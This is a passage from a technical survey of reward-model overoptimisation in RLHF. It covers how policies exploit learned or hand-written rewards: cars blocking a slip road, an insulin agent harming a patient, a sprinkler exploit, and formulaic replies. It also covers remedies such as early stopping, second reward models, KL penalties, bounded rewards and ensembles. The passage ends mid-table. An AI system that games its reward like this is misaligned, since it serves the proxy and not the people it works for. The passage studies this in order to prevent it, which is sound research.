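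Continuing from the previous round's policy saves compute but keeps that policy's faults. In these runs, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Runs that handled the comparisons the same way but restarted from the original policy improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's responses after so much training. If a policy nearly always writes the same kind of response, the algorithm has few better alternatives to reinforce, however good the new reward model is.

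The mixture starts each round from a point between the previous round's starting and final parameters. Its average result improved steadily, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover. Restarting from the original policy discards the policy's training but keeps the labellers' comparisons in the dataset. It also makes every round a kind of retraining test, which the pooled data suit well because they include responses from the original policy as well as from later, better ones.

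Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every configuration. The proxy's scores still diverged from the gold model's when the policy moved far from its starting point. Increasing the reward models to 160 million parameters helped most when the policy trained on the average or lowest score from all the rounds' models, and those methods then performed nearly as well as pooling the data. All the models in the study were tiny by current standards, and human labellers would be less consistent than a gold reward model, so the number of useful rounds could be quite different in practice.

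### Updating without new labels

New comparisons take time to collect, so several groups have looked for ways to keep the reward model up to date without them. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the policy's hidden states, which are the long lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer of a language model. They found that responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than responses with different labels, especially in the deeper layers.

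The R2M method passes the policy's last-layer hidden states to the reward model through a small attention module, which learns which parts to use. The large language model inside the reward model stays frozen. After each policy update, the system collects new hidden states for the latest responses and takes the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring response to each prompt as the winner and loser of a new comparison. The attention module and the final scoring layer then train on these pairs. The hidden states do not affect the score at first and gain weight as training proceeds.

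The table shows results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy trained with RLOO. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2 and are corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Reward model used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 22.9% |
| Frozen | 28.4% |
| Frozen, after extra training on labelled pairs | 30.5% |
| Only the scoring layer updated, with its own labels | 31.0% |
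| R2M without updates | 24.4% |
| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |
| R2M | 34.5% |

R2M also raised the win rate with GRPO, from 29.5% to 35.6%, and with a smaller Qwen policy. The reward model's accuracy on a public test set rose from 72.3% to 78.6% during the Llama run without any new labels. The last three rows suggest that the hidden states contain useful information, but that the reward model has to be trained to use them.

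The weakness of this approach is that the reward model trains on its own labels. If it overrates confident answers, it will tend to label the most confident answer as the winner, and training on that label strengthens the error. In Atari, loopholes closed because a labeller saw the exploit and corrected the reward model, but R2M has no such outside source of correction.

An additional loss term makes this more of a concern. It encourages the reward model to separate responses that it scores almost equally, and it is lowest when one response scores far above the rest. Huang and colleagues argue that the term doesn't create false distinctions, because random noise in the scores averages out over many prompts, but an error that recurs on every prompt wouldn't average out. R2M also moved the policy further from the reference policy than ordinary RLOO did. The win rates show that this was an improvement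 after 51,200 sampled responses, but they don't show what would happen in a longer run.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

Sometimes a developer already has a reward function that is right about most situations and badly wrong about a few. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the hand-written reward and use comparisons to learn a correction g:

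$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s')$$

One of their test cases is a simulated motorway where some of the cars are self-driving. The written reward is the average speed of all vehicles. The self-driving cars learn to block the slip road, which keeps traffic already on the motorway moving fast but stops other cars from joining. In another test case, the agent doses insulin for a simulated diabetes patient. The written reward emphasises the cost of treatment, and the agent saves money in ways that harm the patient's health.

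Each round of repair trains a policy on the current reward and compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few demonstrations. A neural network then learns the correction g from all the comparisons so far. Its loss is the usual one plus two penalties. If the written reward ranks a pair correctly, the first penalty keeps the correction close to zero for both trajectories. If it ranks the pair wrongly, the second penalty keeps the correction close to zero for the better trajectory only.

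Suppose the written reward gives 10 for blocking the slip road and 6 for letting cars merge, but the labeller prefers letting them merge. Either raising the reward for merging to 11 or lowering the reward for blocking to 5 would fix the order. The second penalty favours lowering the reward for blocking, which suits written rewards that set too high a value on something undesirable. Without the penalties, the correction tended to raise the reward of poor actions that happened to appear in the reference policy's trajectories.

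The researchers tested the method in four environments, using labels simulated from the true reward. It matched or beat learning a reward from scratch in all four, and usually needed fewer comparisons to reach good performance. It also worked when the written reward was too low for good behaviour, and in most cases when the reference policy acted at random. It did not recover good performance in the one environment where the researchers replaced the written reward with a random function.

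The reference policy matters because fresh labels are not always informative. In a small gridworld, the agent has to water tomatoes, but the written reward is also high when it stands at a sprinkler that makes them all look watered. An alternative method compared only the trained policy's trajectories, all of which headed for the sprinkler. They differed mainly in how many tomatoes the agent passed on the way, so the comparisons raised the reward for the route to the sprinkler and the agent never explored the rest of the grid. A reference policy that doesn't go to the sprinkler lets the labeller prefer trajectories that avoid it.

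Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that, once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes perfect labels and a policy that fully maximises the current reward. Real training stops before the policy reaches that maximum, and the repaired reward may have errors that only further training would expose.

The researchers checked this by training new policies on the repaired rewards. In the traffic, glucose and pandemic-control environments, the new policies were close to optimal after the same amount of training as in the repair rounds. With further training, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic environments but eventually deteriorated in the glucose environment. The repair had corrected only the faults that policies found within the number of training steps used in the repair rounds, so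 the researchers recommend training any new policy on a repaired reward for that same number of steps.

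## Deciding how long to train

Whether the reward model is frozen or updated, the developer has to decide when to stop training the policy. The developer can't determine this from the proxy reward, because it usually keeps rising after the true reward has begun to fall. Stopping too late produces a policy that exploits the reward model's errors, as in the glucose-control environment, while stopping too early gives up real improvement.

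### The first careful measurement

Tracking the true reward with human judges takes many labels at many points in every run. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a gold reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one built for InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing.

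They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty. The policy had already learned from human demonstrations. In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers found that two simple formulas fit the average gold score:

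$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

The gold score is 0 for the starting policy. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and can differ between reward models. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly its curve bends downwards. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to the policy leaving the reward model's training data, and the shortfall in α to random errors like the independent noise described earlier.

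The researchers chose the formulas because they fit the measurements, not because a theory predicted them. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start of training, where its slope is infinite. The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores well for n up to 60,000, which is a stricter test than fitting data already collected.

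The curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts are much less regular. One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?". A 12-million-parameter proxy chose these answers:

| Responses sampled | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled text about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
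| 3,000 to 10,000 | A borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score goes up and down several times, so a developer can't find its peak by watching a few favourite prompts. The gold model scored "pothole" above "sponge", the usual answer. The model is a convenient substitute for human judgement, but it has its own errors, and the study can't detect overoptimisation that comes from them.

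### What the curves imply for a run

The slope of the reinforcement learning curve is α − β log d − β. Setting this to zero puts the peak at

$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},$$

where the gain over the starting policy is βd\*. At m times that distance, the policy has a fraction m(1 − log m) of the peak gain, whatever the values of α and β.

Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence in these runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The multiple m therefore also describes the length of the run:

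| Length of run, relative to the peak | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 0% |

These percentages are extrapolated from a fitted curve, not measured. They also assume that d grows steadily, but under a strong KL penalty it levels off. If the curve is about right, though, training for twice as long as it takes to reach the peak loses more of the possible gain than stopping halfway there. Suppose a developer knows only that the peak is at either 1,000 or 2,000 steps. Stopping at 1,000 keeps at least 85% of the possible gain, while stopping at 2,000 might keep only 61%.

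For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. The KL divergence is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. A developer would need to sample over 4,000 responses to lose the whole gain if the best value of n were 16, and about 50 billion if it were 1,000. Sampling too many responses therefore rarely makes the system worse than its starting point, though the results may well be worse than with a smaller sample.

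PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Best-of-n only picks from the original policy's outputs, whereas each PPO step modifies the policy left by the previous step. Gao and colleagues found the methods more alike when they compared them at equal proxy scores. At first, PPO needed a larger rise in the proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher.

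### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

In the PPO runs, α was almost the same for every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as the reward models grew. The KL divergence at which the gold score peaks depends exponentially on α/β, so a small change in β can move the peak a long way. For example, if α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the gold score peaks at 55 nats with a gain of 0.74. Lowering β to 0.09 moves the peak to 106 nats and raises the gain to 0.93. The run length may therefore need to change substantially when the reward model is replaced.

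Training reward models on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did hardly better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the data barely helped. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

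Policy size had surprisingly little effect on when to stop. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher gold score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This suggests that a developer could find the peak with a small policy, using less compute, and stop a large one at the same KL divergence. However, the evidence covers only two sizes from one model family, and Razin and colleagues found that policies can respond differently to the same reward model, so it is worth checking that the peak carries over.

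Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. The penalty acted like early stopping, because it made the policy stop moving away from the initial policy sooner. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also used the formula to predict the effect of collecting new labels and retraining the reward model during a run. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, α and β stay constant, and the distances add up. The total gain is then

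$$d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

Under the formula, k rounds would put the peak k times further away and make the gain there k times as large, so four rounds would quadruple the gain from one. Wolf and colleagues' results were much less favourable, especially when the policy continued from the previous round, as the formula assumes. The formula leaves out the loss of variety that heavy optimisation causes, so it is at best a guide to the first few rounds.

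### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, based on a simple selection problem. If somebody draws N values from a bell curve with standard deviation σ and keeps the largest, its expected height above the average is at most σ√(2 log N). A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different responses, so it can identify only so good a response. The KL divergence K imposes a similar limit, because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate on the best responses. Together, the two limits on the gain Δ are

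$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of responses that would be relevant to any one prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, the comparisons contain no further information that could justify moving the policy. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 1%, this happens at about 7.6 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only 2.3 nats. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the formula is more useful for adjusting a budget that has already worked than for setting the first one.

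To test the rule, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M). They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the value of n that gave the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) was the best fit by a clearer margin. According to the fitted curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes from the first 10,000 or so.

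Growth was similarly slow when the researchers added random noise that changed a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-n with tilting, which reweights the sampled responses to imitate the best policy under a KL penalty. They did not train any policies with reinforcement learning, so the experiments don't show whether PPO or GRPO would reach these peaks or what KL divergence they would need.

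### Newer policies and reward models trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning on newer models has produced the same rise and fall. Wolf and colleagues, for example, saw a first-round collapse with open Pythia models and a different gold model. They also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores every 300 steps. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergences, which the average scores alone did not show.

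Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, studied two reward models trained on human preferences instead of a gold model's labels. One learned from clinical psychologists' judgements of counselling replies, and the other learned from people's choices between short stories. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model against each for 200 steps and tested its checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) on a separate benchmark.

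The learned reward rose throughout both runs, but the counselling score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the writing score fell from 58.9 to 54.8. Repeating the counselling evaluation with two other judge models gave the same pattern. The policy also became formulaic. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

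Training still needed a stopping point even with better reward model data. The researchers added about 15,000 comparisons aimed at the behaviours the policy had exploited and retrained the counselling reward model. In the next run, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the bad behaviours were new.

The judges in these benchmarks were language models, and Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences to future work. None of these experiments had people rate the policy throughout a run. The pattern is therefore well established for model-based measures of quality, but the peak could come at a different point in training for human readers.

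### How long current runs last

The longest published training runs on language models mostly use rewards that a program can check. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with rewards based on automatic checks of its answers and their format. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training.

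DeepSeek-R1 needed a learned reward for qualities such as helpfulness. Its final reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,700 steps, but the developers used the learned reward only in the last 400 because using it for longer could lead to reward hacking. In one run of about 700 steps, the helpfulness reward rose while performance on programming problems fell.

This short phase may still have helped. Over the whole final stage, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while its mathematics and programming scores changed much less. General instructions entered the training mix at the same time as the learned reward, so the figures don't isolate the effect of either.

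Step counts are hard to compare when batch sizes differ, but R1-Zero and the runs by Baldo and colleagues both used 512 responses per step. R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million responses and was still improving late in the run. The counselling and writing policies peaked before 102,400 responses.

| Run | Reward | Steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues | Automatic checks | 10,400 | Large, lasting improvement |
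| R1's final stage, Guo and colleagues | Automatic checks, plus a learned reward for the last 400 steps | 1,700 | Large improvement on general instructions |
| First round, Wolf and colleagues | Learned | 6,000 | Collapse at high KL divergence |
| Counselling and writing, Baldo and colleagues | Learned from human preferences | 200 | Quality peaked, then fell |

Some long runs rely on a learned reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes 1,500-step runs with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy. Periodically replacing the reference policy with the latest policy gave better gold scores than a KL penalty that was fixed or weakened over time. Ibarz and colleagues trained Atari agents on learned rewards for 50 million steps, but people kept adding labels and the reward model kept changing. The evidence for short runs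 therefore applies mainly to frozen reward models.

Longer training can make an agent worse on new tasks even when a program checks the reward. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes agents that learned to gain administrator access on practice Linux systems, with a program confirming each success. Over 1,000 steps, their success rate on the training systems stayed high. On new systems, it was between 87% and 90% at the best checkpoints but fell to between 75% and 87% by the end, depending on the version of the reward.

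Lambert would call this overfitting, because the agent gets worse on new examples of the same task. In overoptimisation, the agent gets better at earning the proxy reward even on new examples, but that reward is wrong. More varied training systems should therefore help the security agents, but more varied prompts wouldn't stop a reward model from overrating replies that begin with "Okay".

### Stopping at a KL budget

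The simplest rule is to choose a maximum KL divergence and stop when the policy reaches it. Training systems usually compute the divergence anyway, so the rule adds no computation. A developer can also predict when the policy will reach the limit. If the divergence is 1 nat after 100 steps and there is no KL penalty, the quadratic pattern implies about 4 nats at 200 steps and 25 at 500. Developers also watch the divergence partly because an unexpectedly large value can reveal a bug.

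Choosing the budget is the difficult part. It has to come from an earlier run with the same algorithm and a similar reward model, since a budget for best-of-n would stop PPO far too soon. A new reward model needs a new budget because the position of the peak is very sensitive to β.

KL divergence also measures how much the policy changes, regardless of whether the change is good. Harmless rewording increases it without affecting either reward, while a narrow but damaging change can increase it only slightly. Suppose the starting policy opens 1% of its replies with "Okay" and the trained one 60%. That change alone requires only about 2.1 nats, so a limit of 20 nats leaves room for several such habits.

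The measured divergence also depends on the choice of reference policy. In the DeepSeek-R1 runs, the developers replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. After each replacement, the divergence from the current reference restarts near zero, however far the policy has moved overall. To limit divergence over the whole run, a developer has to keep a copy of the original policy and measure against that.

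### Monitoring with a second reward model

A second reward model that isn't used to train the policy can estimate response quality. The developer divides the comparisons into two sets, trains a reward model on each and optimises the policy against only the first model. The second model scores the policy's latest responses at regular intervals. If the first model's score keeps rising while the second's levels off or falls, the policy is probably learning the first model's particular mistakes.

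Lambert describes an early use of this method by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. The two models' scores rose together at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, improvements on the first model no longer carried over to the second. The experiment resembles Gao and colleagues', except that people supplied the labels and the second model was no more reliable than the first.

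Splitting the data leaves fewer comparisons for the reward model used to train the policy. By Aouad and colleagues' rule, halving 100,000 comparisons lowers √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, only from 3.39 to 3.29. A project with 4,000 comparisons would lose much more, because each half would have only 2,000, about the level at which Gao and colleagues' reward models learned almost nothing.

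The main weakness is that the two reward models share errors, because they are usually trained from the same base model, on similar prompts, with labels from the same people. Suppose that over 100 steps the true reward falls by 0.1, but the policy exploits an error that adds 0.4 to the training score, so the training score rises by 0.3. If the second model has half of the same error, its score also rises, by 0.1, and the developer keeps training. A fall in the second score is therefore a good reason to stop, but a rise is only weak evidence that the policy is still improving. Building the second model from a different base model, with labels from different people, should make its errors more independent.

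The developer must also keep the monitoring reward model out of training. A policy trained on the average of both reward models can exploit their shared errors, and the developer would then need a third model for monitoring. Repeatedly using the monitoring model's score to choose checkpoints and settings has a similar but milder effect.

### Evaluating checkpoints

The most direct method is to save the policy regularly, have people compare the checkpoints, and keep the best one. Developers can recognise a peak in quality only after passing it, so they deliberately train somewhat too long and then go back. Saved checkpoints make going back easy, whereas Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that further training is a poor way to repair a policy that has been trained too long.

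Human evaluation needs many labels because neighbouring checkpoints differ little. If people prefer the later checkpoint 55% of the time, it takes around 800 comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split. Comparing each of ten checkpoints with the next would take about 7,000. A practical compromise is to narrow the choice to two or three checkpoints with a benchmark or a second reward model, and use human comparisons only for those.

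People can also overlook behaviour that training has encouraged. Gao and colleagues point out that labellers may choose something that only looks like what they want, and mention a robot hand that learned to appear to grasp a ball. Evaluators who read one reply at a time can also miss repetition. A single counselling reply that begins with "Okay" is acceptable, and the fault becomes visible only when most replies do it. Evaluators should therefore see many responses from each checkpoint together, and counting repeated words and openings also helps.

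A single overall score can hide which qualities are declining most. In the counselling run, the score for clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 at the best checkpoint to 3.54 near the end, while the score for natural, unrepetitive communication fell from 3.29 to 2.52. Tracking the qualities separately would have given a clearer warning.

Picking the checkpoint with the highest score also overstates its quality. In the Linux experiments, the researchers tested a checkpoint every 100 steps with 100 runs each. At a true success rate of 88%, each result has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Among ten equally good checkpoints, the best result would be about 5 points too high on average. Chance could therefore explain part of the apparent decline after the best checkpoint, although it is unlikely to explain a final success rate of 75%. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on fresh examples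 gives a fairer estimate.

Services that run many training jobs at once can use automatic rules to decide when to stop each one. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes a scheduler that stops a job when its scores on downstream evaluations indicate overoptimisation. In a simulation with both healthy and reward-hacking runs, 98% of the jobs the scheduler stopped were hacking, and it wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. It reduced wasted computing by 22% when most of the jobs used RLHF. Stopping every job at a fixed point, or when its loss levelled off, either interrupted far too many healthy runs or caught only about half as many hacking runs. The scheduler has not yet been tested on records of real training runs.

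### Stopping too early

A cautious stopping rule can also end a run that would have kept improving. Evaluation scores are noisy, so if two checkpoints are equally good, the later one will score lower about half the time. A rule that stops at the first drop will therefore usually stop within a few evaluations. Waiting for several low scores in a row avoids most false alarms, and the extra training does no lasting damage if the developer has kept the earlier checkpoints.

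Performance can plateau before a policy has finished learning. In Shang and colleagues' five-response example, the policy stalls on a mediocre response for a long time before it moves on to the best one. R1-Zero's performance jumped at around step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum length of its responses. Someone who stopped training at an earlier plateau might have concluded that the method had reached its limit, when the cap on response length was holding performance back.

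While people are still labelling new behaviour, a temporary fall in the true reward can be part of normal progress. The Atari agents sometimes exploited a loophole in the reward model until new labels closed it and the game score recovered. A frozen reward model gets no such corrections, so the same fall is a much stronger reason to stop training.

Early stopping can only select the best policy that a run passes through. In the counselling experiment, that policy scored 3.69. When Baldo and colleagues corrected the reward during training by adding penalties for newly discovered bad habits, the best checkpoint scored 3.92, and the policy still averaged 3.84 over the last 50 steps. The uncorrected reward had therefore limited the peak to 3.69, and the policy could improve further with a better reward.

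## Limiting how far the policy can exploit the reward model

Early stopping protects a policy from the reward model's errors by ending training. Other measures let training continue but reduce what the policy can gain from these errors. Some restrict the policy, most commonly with a KL penalty, and others make the reward harder to exploit.

### What a KL penalty allows

With a KL penalty of strength β, training on a single prompt maximises

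$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into

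$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is zero when π = π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the best policy.

A reward error enters this formula through the exponential. Overrating a response by e multiplies its odds at the optimum by exp(e/β), whatever score it deserves. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain response once in 10,000 times, and the reward model overrates that response by 1. If all the responses deserve the same score, the overrated one ends up with these probabilities:

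| β | exp(1/β) | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | Over 99.99% |

The penalty contains the error well until β falls to about 0.11, where the response reaches 50%, and then fails abruptly. The harm depends only on the ratio of the error to β, so an error of 0.2 at β = 0.1 does as much harm as an error of 1 at β = 0.5.

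Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work out how the optimum changes the average true reward. The change is a covariance under the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r_{\text{true}}]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_{\text{true}}]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(r_{\text{true}},\ \frac{e^{r_{\text{proxy}}/\beta}}{Z}\right)$$

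The second quantity in the covariance is the factor by which training multiplies a response's probability. The average true reward therefore rises if the responses that gain probability tend to have higher true rewards. Suppose the overrated response has a true reward 1 point lower than the others, but the reward model scores it 1 point higher. The average true reward then falls by 0.0006 at β = 0.5 and by 0.69 at β = 0.1, so making the penalty five times weaker makes the loss about a thousand times larger. The paper proves more generally that the gap between training on the true reward and training on the proxy grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β.

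Before training, a developer can use the same formula, with the proxy in place of the true reward, to estimate the highest achievable proxy reward from samples of the reference policy. Rare errors are likely to be missing from those samples. For example, a response with a probability of 0.0001 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a set of 1,000.

In practice, training doesn't necessarily reach the theoretical limit on reward for a given KL divergence. On a safety task and a summarisation task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling came close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO earned clearly less reward for the same KL divergence.

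### The end point and the path

The 69% figure is compatible with Shang and colleagues' finding that errors on very improbable responses barely matter over a limited run. The figure describes the optimum, which is the end point of training, while their finding concerns the training that leads up to it.

During training, a response's influence on the updates is proportional to its current probability. In an idealised equation for this process, an overrated response that starts at a probability of 0.01% with an advantage of 1 reaches only about 0.011% after 1,000 units of time, if many other responses share the remaining probability. Its probability rises sharply only after around 10,000 units. In a real run that samples 64 responses to the prompt, there is a 99.4% chance that none of them is the overrated response.

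The KL penalty barely affects the first part of this path because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the reference policy, so early updates are nearly the same for every β. A smaller β mainly changes where a long run ends up, which fits Gao and colleagues' observation that the penalty acts like early stopping. A developer still can't rely on the slow start, because updates on similar overrated responses to other prompts can also raise the response's probability.

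A KL penalty also doesn't depend on where the reward model is accurate. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), the comparisons used to train the reward model often come from a different model than the reference policy, so staying close to the reference policy doesn't guarantee staying close to the labelled data. The penalty restricts the policy even where the reward model is right.

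### When very large errors are too common

In the example, the error was only 1 point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine errors with no upper limit in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and call the error heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

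Suppose one reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, and another's with probability e^(−t), which is light-tailed. A policy can raise its average proxy reward by about 1 or more if it writes responses with an error above t in a share 1/t of cases and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. The table shows the KL divergence this requires:

| Size of error | Share of responses | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
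|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Above 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Above 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same proxy gain with less and less divergence by seeking out rarer and larger errors. Its average true reward hardly changes, because it behaves like the reference policy in 99.9% of cases. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies can reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. In the formula for the optimum, Z becomes infinite, so no best policy exists for any β.

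Light tails rule this out, because a small divergence then allows only a small gain in proxy reward. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

Heavy-tailed errors make a catastrophe possible but not certain, because the outcome depends on which policies training finds. Kwa and colleagues consider failure more likely when the developer holds the divergence at a fixed value. The policy can then keep raising the proxy reward by making rare exploits more extreme while the quality of its other responses declines.

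To find out which kind of tail the scores of real reward models have, the researchers tested Starling 7B-alpha and a reward model based on Pythia 1.4B. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores were close to a normal distribution for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

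Random samples rarely include extreme cases, so the researchers also ran a search algorithm that edits a text token by token to raise its Starling score. The highest-scoring text was so improbable that if the Llama model wrote it just 1% of the time, the model would incur about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise its average reward by less than 0.03. A policy could gain far more reward by favouring its own better responses.

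These measurements are reassuring about two reward models from before mid-2024, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. The researchers also measured the total reward rather than the error alone, because isolating the error requires knowing the true reward. A light-tailed total could contain a heavy-tailed error, though this would be unusual.

Light tails don't prevent ordinary overoptimisation either, since Gao and colleagues' policies eventually got worse. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors depend on the quality of the response. In one of their examples, the reward model makes no errors on very good or very bad responses and large random errors on mediocre ones. It is right on average at every level of quality, and all its errors are light-tailed. But almost all the highest scores go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, so optimising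 harder never makes the policy better than mediocre.

### Bounding the reward

A developer can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by limiting the range of the scores. If every score lies between −1 and 1, the optimal policy can raise the odds of one response over another by at most a factor of exp(2/β). At β = 0.5 that factor is 55, so a response that starts with a probability of 0.01% can't rise above about 0.5%, whatever the reward model's error. At β = 0.1 the factor is 485 million, and the limit no longer helps. Rescaling all the scores only changes the effective β and leaves every error the same size relative to the real differences between responses.

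Clipping also discards information, since two responses that both exceed the limit get the same score. Agents that play Atari games often train on score changes clipped to between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues give share trading as an example where clipping would do harm. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

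### Penalising the states a policy visits

For robots and games, the usual KL penalty compares action probabilities, which can be a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, and the reference policy turns right at the first junction 1% of the time. A new policy that always turns right and otherwise acts identically has an average divergence of only 0.005 nats per step, but it spends almost the whole episode in states the reference policy visits in 1% of episodes. Comparing how often the two policies visit each state gives a divergence of about 4.6 nats.

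Kwa and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan that proposes penalising differences in state visits for this reason. The change matters less for language models, because the state is the text so far and a penalty on whole responses already covers state visits. It also doesn't solve the heavy-tail problem if the penalty is still a KL divergence, because a policy could visit an extremely overrated state so rarely that the divergence stays tiny.

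### Combining several reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, a response that one scores too highly will probably not get too high a score from the others. This is why averaging five networks worked in the gridworld retraining test. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining an ensemble's scores into one reward: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

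Suppose five reward models score two responses, and the fifth badly overrates response B:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
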